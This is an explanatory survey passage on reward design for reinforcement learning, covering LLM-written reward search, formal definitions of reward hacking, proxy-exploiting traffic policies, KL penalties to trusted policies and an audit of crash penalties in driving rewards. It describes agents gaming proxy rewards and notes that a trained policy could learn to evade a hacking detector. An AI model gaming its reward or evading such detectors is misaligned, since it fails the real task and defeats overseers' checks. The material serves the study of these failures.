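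Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would go around an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be a better use of the robot's uncertainty. Avoiding everything new could also be dangerous for a car, for example if it stopped on a snowy motorway.

The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that this set can be larger than the set the designer chose from, so Alice could write a simple reward while the robot considers more complicated ones. Someone still has to decide which features those rewards may use.

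### Searching for a reward

Search starts from a different position, in which the designer can score a finished policy but doesn't know what reward would produce a good one. Singh, Lewis and Barto set this out formally in 2009 as the reward design problem. It has four parts: an environment or set of environments *M*, a space of possible rewards 𝓡, a learner 𝒜 that trains a policy on whatever reward it receives, and a fitness score *F* for the resulting policy. The aim is to find

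$$R^*\in\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb E\,[\,F(\mathcal A_M(R))\,]$$

*F* is often too sparse to train on directly, so a learner with limited time can do better on *F* by training on a different reward. Singh and colleagues tried every reward in a small space for a simulated agent that could be hungry or thirsty, and kept the one that produced the highest fitness.

Later researchers used evolutionary algorithms to search larger spaces, and language models then made it practical to search over ordinary computer code. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of its simulator. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and the system trained a policy on each and kept the reward whose policy scored best on *F*. The system then gave that reward back to GPT-4, with a record of how each of its components had changed during training, and GPT-4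 wrote 16 revisions. Each search ran for five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches for each task, so they tried up to 400 rewards per task.

These rewards beat the ones human experts had written on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks. Removing the record of components from the feedback given to GPT-4 cut the average score on one group of tasks by 28.6 per cent, so the record was useful in addition to the final score. Starting from a human reward also helped, even a poor one. Ma, Liang and colleagues suspect that people know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them.

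This was an advance over manual trial and error, which 92 per cent of practitioners reported using in a survey they cite. But the search selected rewards using *F*, and the comparison with the experts used the same *F*. An expert who also wanted the robot to move smoothly would have got no credit for that if *F* didn't measure smoothness.

*Eureka* includes a small test of this problem. A person described what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, and GPT-4 revised the reward using those comments instead of *F*. The new runner was somewhat slower than the one from the ordinary search, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it.

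### Racing without a score

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, went further and kept *F* out of the search altogether. They used Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game, and compared their results with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent with a reward that experts had refined over a long period. They gave their system a deliberately vague instruction to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

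In each round, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions. A filter kept the five that agreed best with the preferences collected so far, and the system trained an agent on each. GPT-4.1, which can process images and text, compared every pair of agents using driving data and up to three minutes of video. The system turned these ten comparisons into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the preference formula above with a score for each agent in place of a return. One of the researchers watched the top-ranked agent and wrote comments, and the next round started from that agent's reward function. After four rounds, the researchers trained a final agent for five times as long.

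They repeated the whole process ten times, and did the same for two simpler versions. In the final test, each agent started last in four-lap races against 19 cars controlled by the game. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Version | Valid agents | Better average place than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
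| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full system, with a language model's comments instead | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Trying several rewards per round helped, but having a person comment on the agents' behavior helped far more. Without human comments, the agents mostly broke the limits on collisions and leaving the track. The instruction asked for good sportsmanship, which the language model could presumably define, but the system needed a person to notice when an agent wasn't showing it.

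GPT-4.1's comparisons matched human judgements fairly well. Ten people who knew the game agreed with one another on about 79 per cent of pairs, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them on 74 per cent. With video alone, its agreement fell to 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The filter probably contributed little, because it predicted results reliably only after about 100 comparisons and each search collected at most 40.

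All 200 rewards the researchers analysed included terms for making progress, avoiding collisions and staying on the track. When the researchers adjusted only the weights of the terms, nearly all the rewards could closely match the best one the system had found. GPT-4o therefore seems to have been better at choosing the terms for a racing reward than at weighting them. Adjusting the weights didn't fix everything, though. When the researchers retrained two weak agents with adjusted weights, one finished higher but collided more.

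The search also took a lot of computing time. Training GT Sophy takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each search trained 20 agents for about two days each, or roughly 40 days on the same equipment, before the final training.

### Who supplies the score

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues write that producing new behaviour directly from text eliminates the need for manual reward design. As evidence, they had the system train one agent to race in reverse and another to drift, each with a single search. The claim is largely fair if "manual reward design" means writing and adjusting code, but people may still have to decide what good driving is. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that designing a fitness score is not necessarily easier than designing a reward.

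Their own system relied on outside judgement at several points. One person's comments guided the search, and ten people's choices showed that GPT-4.1 could be trusted to compare agents. The test of sportsmanship used limits taken from GT Sophy, an agent whose reward people had designed by hand, and a team starting on a new task would have no such agent to take limits from.

Work from 2026 has improved the search for rewards, but most methods still rely on a score to judge the candidates. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges candidate rewards in a tree and uses a measure such as success rate to decide which branches to extend. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) gives a language-model agent more freedom over how to search, but an evaluator still scores every candidate. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) judges candidates by the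 satellite network's simulated performance. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies reward search to training language models, on questions with known answers.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, provides the best evidence that a search can work without a benchmark score. The researchers compared six published methods on up to 21 simulated control tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. They also tested 30 variations of the search, of which only four clearly helped. Combining a few simple choices produced two new methods, which ranked first and second overall. The second, ERA-U, relies on a model's judgement of images from each run and has no access to the benchmark score, yet it beat all but one of the published methods that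 use it.

This strong result suggests that a model's judgement can sometimes replace a score during the search. But the researchers developed ERA-U by trying 24 configurations and checking them against the benchmark score on four of the tasks. ERA-U's ranking held up when they left those tasks out, so it wasn't simply fitted to them. They still needed a score to find out which configuration worked and whether the judge could be trusted.

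The same study gives reasons to doubt both the human judges and the benchmark scores. Only two raters, both researchers on the study, watched recordings and rated how far each policy had completed its task. On simple tasks with a robot arm, such as opening a drawer, their ratings followed the benchmark closely, with a correlation of 0.78. On tasks where a robot assists a patient, the correlation was only 0.36, partly because viewers can't see how hard a robot is pressing. One policy scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it once pushed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms, which is reason enough to reject it.

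These methods suit games and simulated robots because a computer can score hundreds of policies without human input, and a bad policy does no harm. Driving researchers can also use a simulator, but they still have to choose the score. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses models that process images and text to write rewards for overtaking, merging and crossing unsignalled junctions. Its fitness score is the share of tasks that the car completes successfully. A search guided by that score won't favor a car that merges smoothly over one that makes the driver behind brake hard, unless the definition of success includes the difference. REvolve, an earlier method aimed at tasks such as driving, instead relies on people to compare videos, which takes their time in every round.

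A search for an email-completion reward would need real or simulated writers. Trying 400 rewards on real writers would give people hundreds of half-trained assistants, most of them bad. Simulated writers would make the search easier to run, but its result would depend on how the designer expected people to react to suggestions. Either way, the designer would first have to choose a score for comparing the rewards.

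## When a proxy reward comes apart from the task

Any score for driving or email completion will almost certainly be a proxy. Average speed might stand in for a good journey, or the number of accepted suggestions for time saved. A good proxy can become a poor one once someone tries to raise it. This is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. For example, a low admission rate is a fair sign that a university is sought after, but it becomes less reliable if the university rejects its best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

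### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem its first formal definition. Let *J* be a policy's expected return under the true reward and *J̃* its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

$$\tilde J(\pi)<\tilde J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi)>J(\pi')$$

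A proxy reward is hackable if, within a given set of policies, switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the proxy is unhackable. An unhackable proxy can still give equal returns to two policies whose true returns differ.

Suppose a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and none for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

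The robot has only eight policies to choose from. Unhackable pairs of rewards are much rarer when the set includes every stochastic policy, meaning every policy that may choose its actions at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Their abstract mentions only the second case, which makes the result sound stronger than it is.

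An invented example with two attributes shows why the result holds. A car can take three routes to work. The true reward is −1 per minute and −2 per harsh stop, while the proxy depends only on the minutes.

| Policy | Minutes | Harsh stops | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 20 | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Town centre | 24 | 4 | −24 | −32 |
| Back lanes | 30 | 2 | −30 | −34 |
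| Coin toss between ring road and back lanes | 25 | 1 | −25 | −27 |

If the car must stick to one route, the two rewards rank the three policies in the same order, so they are unhackable. They become hackable if the car may also choose by coin toss, because switching from the coin toss to the town centre raises the proxy return by 1 and lowers the true return by 5.

Each policy can be plotted as a point on a plane, with minutes on one axis and harsh stops on the other. Returns are weighted sums of the two, so policies with equal returns lie on a straight line. The lines for the proxy have a different slope from the lines for the true reward. If the available policies fill any area of the plane, however small, some small change in policy raises one return and lowers the other. For example, saving a minute but adding a harsh stop raises the proxy return by one point and lowers the true return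 by one point. The full proof uses the same idea, with an axis for every combination of state and action.

Restricting the policies helps only if it removes all such patches. Skalse and colleagues show that keeping only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, isn't enough. They also claimed that with a finite set of policies, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition that the policies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy can rank them correctly, reverse them or tie them, and none of these gives a useful simplification.

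The definition is very strict. It counts the proxy in the commuting example as hackable even though both rewards make the ring road the best policy, so a learner that finished training would do the right thing. It also covers behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, a case designers don't need to plan for. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it clearly too restrictive, arguing that a good definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the task. A hackable reward makes reward hacking possible, but experiments are needed to measure how often it happens.

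### Raising average speed by stopping cars

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran early experiments of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. In one, simulated cars merge from a slip road onto a busy highway. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and a learned policy controls the acceleration of the rest. The policy receives the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly in front and behind. The true reward is higher for shorter commutes and gentler acceleration. The proxy reward uses average speed instead of average commute time, and the two seem like similar measures.

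Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed highway traffic. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This raised average speed because the highway cars, which were far more numerous, no longer had to make room, but it also raised average commute time because the passengers on the slip road were stuck.

Average speed and average trip time can both rise when merging cars stop. Suppose there are 20 cars on a kilometre of highway and two on the slip road. If the two merge, the highway cars travel at 20 metres per second and the merging cars at 15, so the average speed is 19.5 metres per second and the average trip takes 52 seconds. If the two stop, the highway cars can travel at 25 metres per second, which raises the average speed to 22.7. But if the stopped cars wait ten minutes before the simulation ends, the average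 time is at least 91 seconds. The average time keeps rising while they wait, but the average speed falls no further because their speed is already zero.

The policy's behaviour changed suddenly at a certain network size, where the proxy return jumped and the true return fell sharply. Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty proxies in four settings (traffic, a Covid outbreak, insulin dosing and an Atari game), varying network size by factors of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks did worse on the true reward, and in four of those five cases the drop was sudden. Giving the policy finer control over acceleration in the traffic setting also lowered the true return, while the proxy return stayed about the same.

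These networks were tiny by current standards. The trusted policy that Pan and colleagues used for comparison in the merging task had a single hidden layer of four units. The experiments show that a more capable learner can find an exploit that a weaker one misses, but a car company can't use them to predict the network size at which that will happen.

Checking whether the proxy correlates with the true reward wouldn't have caught most of these problems. Over 30 runs of each policy tested, the two rewards usually had a clear positive correlation, even where agents exploited the proxy. The exception was average speed in the merging task, which correlated negatively with the true reward. The check could therefore have caught this problem, the most striking of the examples, provided that somebody could measure the true reward.

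Even the true reward can be disputed. In the insulin task, the proxy was the risk to the patient's health, and the true reward was based on the cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure for a patient who is short of money, but many other patients would presumably prefer the "misaligned" policy.

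Pan and colleagues made their proxies faulty on purpose, so their five failures out of nine don't estimate how often ordinary rewards fail. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) gives rates for rewards that language models wrote, without deliberate faults, for 20 tasks requiring dexterous handling of objects. Agents exploited 10.4 per cent of the rewards from one method, Eureka, and 4.7 per cent of those from another, URDP, collecting high reward while failing the task. A larger share, 21.2 and 12.6 per cent respectively, gave the agents too little guidance to learn anything. These figures come from a paper that proposes a competing method. They also depend on having a measure of success for every task, without which the exploited rewards would have looked like the best ones.

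### Tuning by trial and error

All eight driving papers whose authors described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* tested the practice in Hungry Thirsty, a version of the small world in which Singh and colleagues first searched for rewards. Food is in one corner of a grid and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

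The researchers first trained a Q-learning agent on each of 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents scored during training. They then did this again with a different discount factor or learning rate. The new rankings barely correlated with the old ones (0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order). One reward kept the agent fed for about 5,000 to 20,000 training steps at a discount factor of 0.99, and for 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8. When they compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

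A reward that works well with one learner may therefore work badly with another, even if it describes the task correctly. If researchers compare algorithms using a reward tuned for one of them, the comparison may partly measure the tuning.

The researchers then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could. The participants chose the algorithm, its settings and the reward, and knew how the researchers would score the agent. Sixteen of the 30 submitted an invalid reward, one whose best policy fell short on the true score in at least one layout of the grid. Twenty-five of the rewards were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 when they were in opposite corners.

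Most participants had rated how good it was to be in each state, without considering how the rewards would add up. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting about 0.3 per step, even though the order of the states seems sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away. Even if the agent reaches it without getting thirsty, it collects 2.7 points on the way and about 10 while eating until thirst returns, then loses 9 on the way back. The total is 3.7 points over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step.

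The participants could have used a simpler reward, giving 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97 per cent of the participants added something to that reward.

The study also tested whether people had tuned their rewards too closely to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold was low, since keeping the agent fed for 20,000 more steps out of a million counted as better, but some gaps were large. One participant rejected a reward that kept an agent fed for 138,092 steps and submitted one that kept it fed for only 1,031 with the same algorithm.

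An hour with a toy problem is not much like a professional project, and an experienced team would probably catch some of these mistakes. But unlike the participants, a team working on a car or an email assistant doesn't know the true score.

### Measuring a reward before training

Checking a reward by training a policy on it is slow, and the result depends on the learning algorithm. Several metrics avoid this training by comparing the reward directly with something more reliable.

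The numerical difference between two rewards doesn't measure how differently they rank policies. Doubling every number in a reward can produce a large difference without changing the ranking. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, measures the distance between two reward functions. It first removes any potential-based shaping from both, then computes the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of states and actions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. EPIC is easy to use because it can be computed without knowing how the environment behaves.

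In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) use that extra knowledge to remove more of the irrelevant differences, such as those between rewards that vary with the next state but have the same average. They then scale both rewards to the same size and measure the distance between them. A simplified version compares only the weights in the commuting example, with each pair scaled to length 1. The proxy that ignores harsh stops is then 1.05 away from the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 2. A proxy that deducted 1.5 points per harsh stop would be only 0.12 away.

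A STARC distance of zero means that two rewards rank all policies identically. A small distance limits the harm that can come from using the proxy. If switching from π₁ to π₂ does not lower the proxy return, then

$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\,\bigl(\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)\bigr)\,d(R,\tilde R)$$

Here *d* is the distance between the two rewards, and *U* is a constant for the environment and the version of STARC in use. The possible loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a fixed multiple of the distance. There is a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some change of policy is harmful. Unlike hackability, which is a yes-or-no property, the distance indicates how bad the hacking could be.

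EPIC has no such guarantee. Its bound depends on the size of the true reward's values, which shaping can inflate without making any policy better or worse. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC's distance had a correlation of 0.778 with the loss from using the wrong reward, compared with 0.856 for a similar version of STARC. Estimates are rougher in continuous environments. On a simulated robot arm, STARC ranked four rewards in the expected order of distance from the true one, but estimated a distance of 0.9 for a reward whose real distance was zero.

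To use either measure, researchers have to write out the true reward as a function. They can do this when they test whether a reward-learning method recovers a reward they already know, but nobody can do it for city driving.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace the true reward with a person's rankings. The person compares some trajectories, or gambles between trajectories. If the reward puts *P* pairs in the same order as the person and *Q* pairs in the opposite order, and there are no ties, the trajectory alignment coefficient is

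$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. In one example, a reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a safe trip and a 10 per cent chance of a crash therefore has an expected reward of 4, which ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. The four options form six pairs, and the reward ranks the other five correctly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

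That score looks respectable, but the reward accepts a one-in-ten chance of crashing. The coefficient gives every pair equal weight, so whoever chooses the pairs has to include the ones that matter. For a car, those would include gambles with small chances of serious harm, which people may find hard to judge.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The practitioners chose the better reward 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient and 93 per cent with it. The test was favourable because the researchers generated the "expert" rankings from the known score. Twelve trajectories were enough to estimate the coefficient well in that small world. The filter in Ma and colleagues' Gran Turismo search used a version of the coefficient calculated from a model's preferences instead of a person's.

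*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, which used real human judgements. One of the researchers compared clips of a simulated spacecraft landing, and 11 practitioners tried to match those preferences by adjusting a reward's eight weights. The six who could see the coefficient produced rewards whose agents landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The standard errors were close to 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The task was still hard work with the coefficient, taking an average of 44 adjustments, compared with 50 without it.

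The researchers then developed a smooth version of the coefficient that can train a reward model directly. On three simulated tasks, it did at least as well as the usual method of learning from preferences. But a high coefficient on the comparisons used for training is not independent evidence, so a designer would need to hold back some comparisons for checking.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

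Designers can also accept that a proxy is faulty and limit how hard the agent pursues it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice requires restricting the available policies or controlling the optimisation. A common way to do this is to start with a policy that people already trust, such as one trained to imitate competent humans, and penalise the agent for departing from it. Training then maximises

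$$\tilde J(\pi)-\beta\,D(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π_ref is the trusted policy, *D* measures how far the new policy's choices differ from it, and β sets the price of a difference. For a single choice between actions, and with the most common measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\tilde R(a)/\beta}$$

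Suppose a trusted driver merges from the slip road 99 times out of 100 and stops the other time, while the proxy reward for stopping is 3 points higher than for merging. With β at 3, the new policy stops about 3 per cent of the time. This rises to 17 per cent with β at 1 and 80 per cent with β at 0.5. A high enough β keeps the exploit rare even if the designer never identified it.

The argument for this remedy uses the same weighted sums that make most proxies hackable. A policy's true return is the sum of the true rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If those frequencies stay close to the trusted policy's, the true return must stay close too. The designer can bound the difference without knowing the true reward, as long as they know how large it can be.

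For cars, this guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the penalty for a crash is so large. If a collision carries a penalty of 5,000 points, one extra collision in a thousand trips hardly changes the frequencies but lowers the average reward by 5 points per trip. Small differences from the trusted policy at each step can also lead the car into quite different situations. Even a small neighbourhood of policies contains the kind of region that makes two rewards hackable, so staying close to the trusted policy limits the damage but doesn't rule it out.

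Pan and colleagues tried to detect reward hacking after training by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy and flagging the policies that differed most. Their three detectors scored between 45 and 89 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance and 100 per cent is perfect, and each fell below 60 per cent on at least one task. The best detector scored 71 per cent on the policies trained on average speed in the merging task. These tests were small, with at most 23 policies per task, but they suggest that the distance from a trusted policy does not, on its own, reliably show whether a change is harmful. If a detector were built into training, the policy could also learn to evade it.

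The main drawback of staying close to the trusted policy is that the penalty also holds back improvements. If stopping on the slip road had been a real improvement worth 3 points, the formula would have made it just as rare. An action that the trusted policy never takes stays at zero probability however good it is. A car that has to drive much as people do may keep following other cars too closely if people do.

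The choice of β therefore depends on how much the designer trusts the proxy compared with the reference policy. In a typical case of reward hacking, the true return rises with the proxy for a while and then falls, so the best β would let training stop near the peak. Finding that peak requires some measure of the true return. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward only to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, and then validating the policy before deployment.

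## Eight checks applied to published driving rewards

The measures in the last section need either the true reward or a person's rankings. Knox and colleagues wanted tests that a designer could use without either, so they drew up eight checks and applied them to published driving research. Most of the checks need only arithmetic or honest reflection. Failing a check reveals a problem, or at least a reason to look for one, but passing all eight would not show that a reward is good.

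The audit covered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. These included every paper the researchers had found at a leading robotics or machine learning venue when the survey began, plus some from respected venues for driving research. The researchers arbitrarily chose ten of the 19 for close study and wrote to their authors for missing details. Half of the ten used CARLA, an open simulator of town driving.

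| Check | What counts as failing | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, with no guarantee that this is harmless | Flaw | 13 of 19 clearly use shaping |
| 2. Preference order | The reward ranks a plainly worse trip above a better one | Flaw | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward favours gambles that people would refuse | Flaw | 9 of 9 |
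| 4. Loopholes | Bad behaviour by the trained policy raises its return | Flaw | One mild case |
| 5. Missing attributes | The reward omits an outcome that matters | Flaw | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two attributes count the same outcome | Warning | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward until the agent did well | Warning | 8 of 8 |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem | Warning | 9 of 10 |

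In the published article, Knox and colleagues treat problems found by the first five checks as flaws and those found by the last three as warnings. The 2022 preprint had four of each, because they then counted a missing attribute only as a warning.

### Paying for a way of driving

For the first check, a designer looks for rewards that describe how to drive instead of what the drive should achieve, and asks whether anything makes them safe. A potential-based bonus would pass because it leaves the best policy unchanged.

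Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly included shaping. Their rewards encouraged cars to overtake, steer straight or keep away from other vehicles, and one penalised having the turn signal on. Such shaping can encourage bad driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten studied closely. None of the eight separated its shaping from its true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and only one of those discussed its harm. That paper reported that cars trained in a racing game missed the best line partly because they always steered towards the centre of the track, the behaviour they were rewarded for.

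Legitimate attributes can also discourage good driving. A penalty for fuel use, for example, discourages accelerating even when accelerating would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues argue that if the weights are right, the fuel saving is far too small to affect such a decision. Giving up some of one true attribute to gain more of another can make the whole trip better, whereas a shaping bonus can rise while the trip gets worse. This distinction is sound in principle, but it depends on having the right weights. A designer who sets the fuel penalty too high has much the same problem as one who adds a bad bonus.

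Deciding what counts as shaping also takes judgement. Knox and colleagues classed two publications as borderline. One rewards the car for keeping to the right-hand lane when it is free, which is a legal duty in some US states and only a driving habit in others.

### A crash or a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compare a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives well until it crashes halfway through the trip. They presume that anyone with a legitimate interest would prefer the parked car.

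Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and deducts 3 for a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway earns 5 points and loses 3, so its return is 2. A parked car's return is 0, so crashing scores higher than staying parked. A penalty of 6 would reverse the order on this trip, but on a 100-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway would already have earned 50 points, and the penalty would again be too small.

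Nine of the ten closely studied papers gave enough information for this comparison. In the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible. The returns below are undiscounted estimates for a car that drives well until it crashes.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
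| Town, CARLA's original benchmark | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town, a method called CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Highway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Town, with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Town, with traffic lights | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

Only the first two rewards rank the parked car above the crash. Knox and colleagues did not calculate returns for the nine publications they studied less closely, but they suspected from reading the rewards that a similar share would fail.

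Some individual weights are startling. The reward in CARLA's original benchmark gives 1 point per metre of progress and, as Knox and colleagues record it, deducts 0.00002 points for complete collision damage. Wrecking the car therefore lowers the reward by as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. CIRL deducts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and 100 for every tenth of a second that the car overlaps the oncoming lane, so a second in the oncoming lane loses ten times as many points as hitting a pedestrian.

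Training on these rewards wouldn't necessarily produce cars that try to crash, since all nine rank arriving above crashing. A crash ranks lower mainly because it ends the trip and forfeits the reward for the rest of it, so a crash loses less reward the nearer the car is to its destination. The wrong ranking matters most when the car should stay where it is because it can't drive safely, as in a snowstorm.

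### Kilometres per crash

A reward can pass the second check and still tolerate far too much risk. The third check therefore compares the parked car with a gamble, in which the car arrives with probability *p* and otherwise crashes halfway. Under the continuity condition from the theory of rational choice, some value of *p* makes the gamble exactly as good as staying parked. This is the indifference point. Knox and colleagues find it from the three returns and convert it into a distance, where *L* is the length of a full trip:

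$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{arrive})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

$$\text{km per crash}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1}{2}\right)L$$

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the added half is the distance covered on the trip that ends in the crash.

With the penalty in the earlier example raised from 3 to 100, a crash halfway has a return of 5 − 100, or −95, while arriving has a return of 10. Setting 10*p* − 95(1 − *p*) equal to 0 gives *p* = 95/105, or about 0.905, which is 9.5 successful trips per crash. Those trips cover 95 kilometres and the crashed trip covers 5, so the indifference point is one crash per 100 kilometres. Because this simple reward gives one point per kilometre, 100 kilometres of driving offsets one crash, and the penalty in points equals the number of kilometres per crash at the indifference point.

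The two rewards that passed the second check do badly on this one. The first comes from LeTS-Drive, a method for driving among pedestrians. It deducts 0.1 points for every tenth of a second and 0.1 for every action that involves acceleration. For a crash, it deducts 1,000 × (*v*² + 0.5) points, where *v* is the car's speed in metres per second. At the experiments' average speed of about 1.35 metres per second, that is more than 2,300 points.

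The penalty looks severe, but parking is expensive too. A car that stays put for the full two minutes loses 120 points, while one that drives to its destination loses only 31, so driving saves about 89. A crash costs about 2,222 points more than parking. Dividing 2,222 by 89 gives 25 successful trips per crash, and since each trip is only about 40 metres long, the indifference point is one crash per 1.02 kilometres. (The appendix to the article prints a crash return of −515.71, which leaves out the speed term. The final figure of 1.02 kilometres matches the correct return, −2,342.)

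The reward for crossing an intersection is simpler. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second, so a car that waits out the 20-second limit loses 1 point. Setting off scores better on average than waiting once the car gets across about five times for each crash, or one crash per 110 metres.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues plotted how far American drivers travel per police-reported collision in the safest age group, 50 to 60, and the least safe, 16 to 17. They also estimated this distance for drunk 16–17-year-olds by assuming that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, from LeTS-Drive, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as these drunk drivers and still be acceptable.

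Together with the figure of 1.02 kilometres, that gives roughly 2,000 kilometres per crash for the drunk teenager and roughly 75,000 for a sober one. With a reward of 1 point per kilometre, the crash penalty would therefore have to be about 2,000 points to require as much care as the drunk teenager takes, and about 75,000 to require as much as the sober one takes.

These comparisons are rough, though only an enormous error could close a 2,000-fold gap. As Knox and colleagues say, the racing game shouldn't have to meet road-safety standards. Police reports miss many minor collisions, which makes people look safer, while a simulator may count every bump. A kilometre among pedestrians is also harder than an average kilometre of American driving. Some of the trip lengths and speeds are assumptions, and Knox and colleagues invite readers to try others. For instance, if the time limit in LeTS-Drive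 were four minutes instead of two, a parked car would lose 240 points and the indifference point would fall to one crash per 0.42 kilometres.

### Loopholes, omissions and habits

The fourth check examines the behaviour of a trained policy. If a car does something undesirable, the designer estimates the return of that trip and of the same trip with the bad behaviour edited out. If the edited trip scores lower, the reward probably contains a loophole. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect that the designers had already noticed any such behaviour and adjusted the reward to stop it. The one example they identified was the racing car's tendency to stay near the centre of the track.

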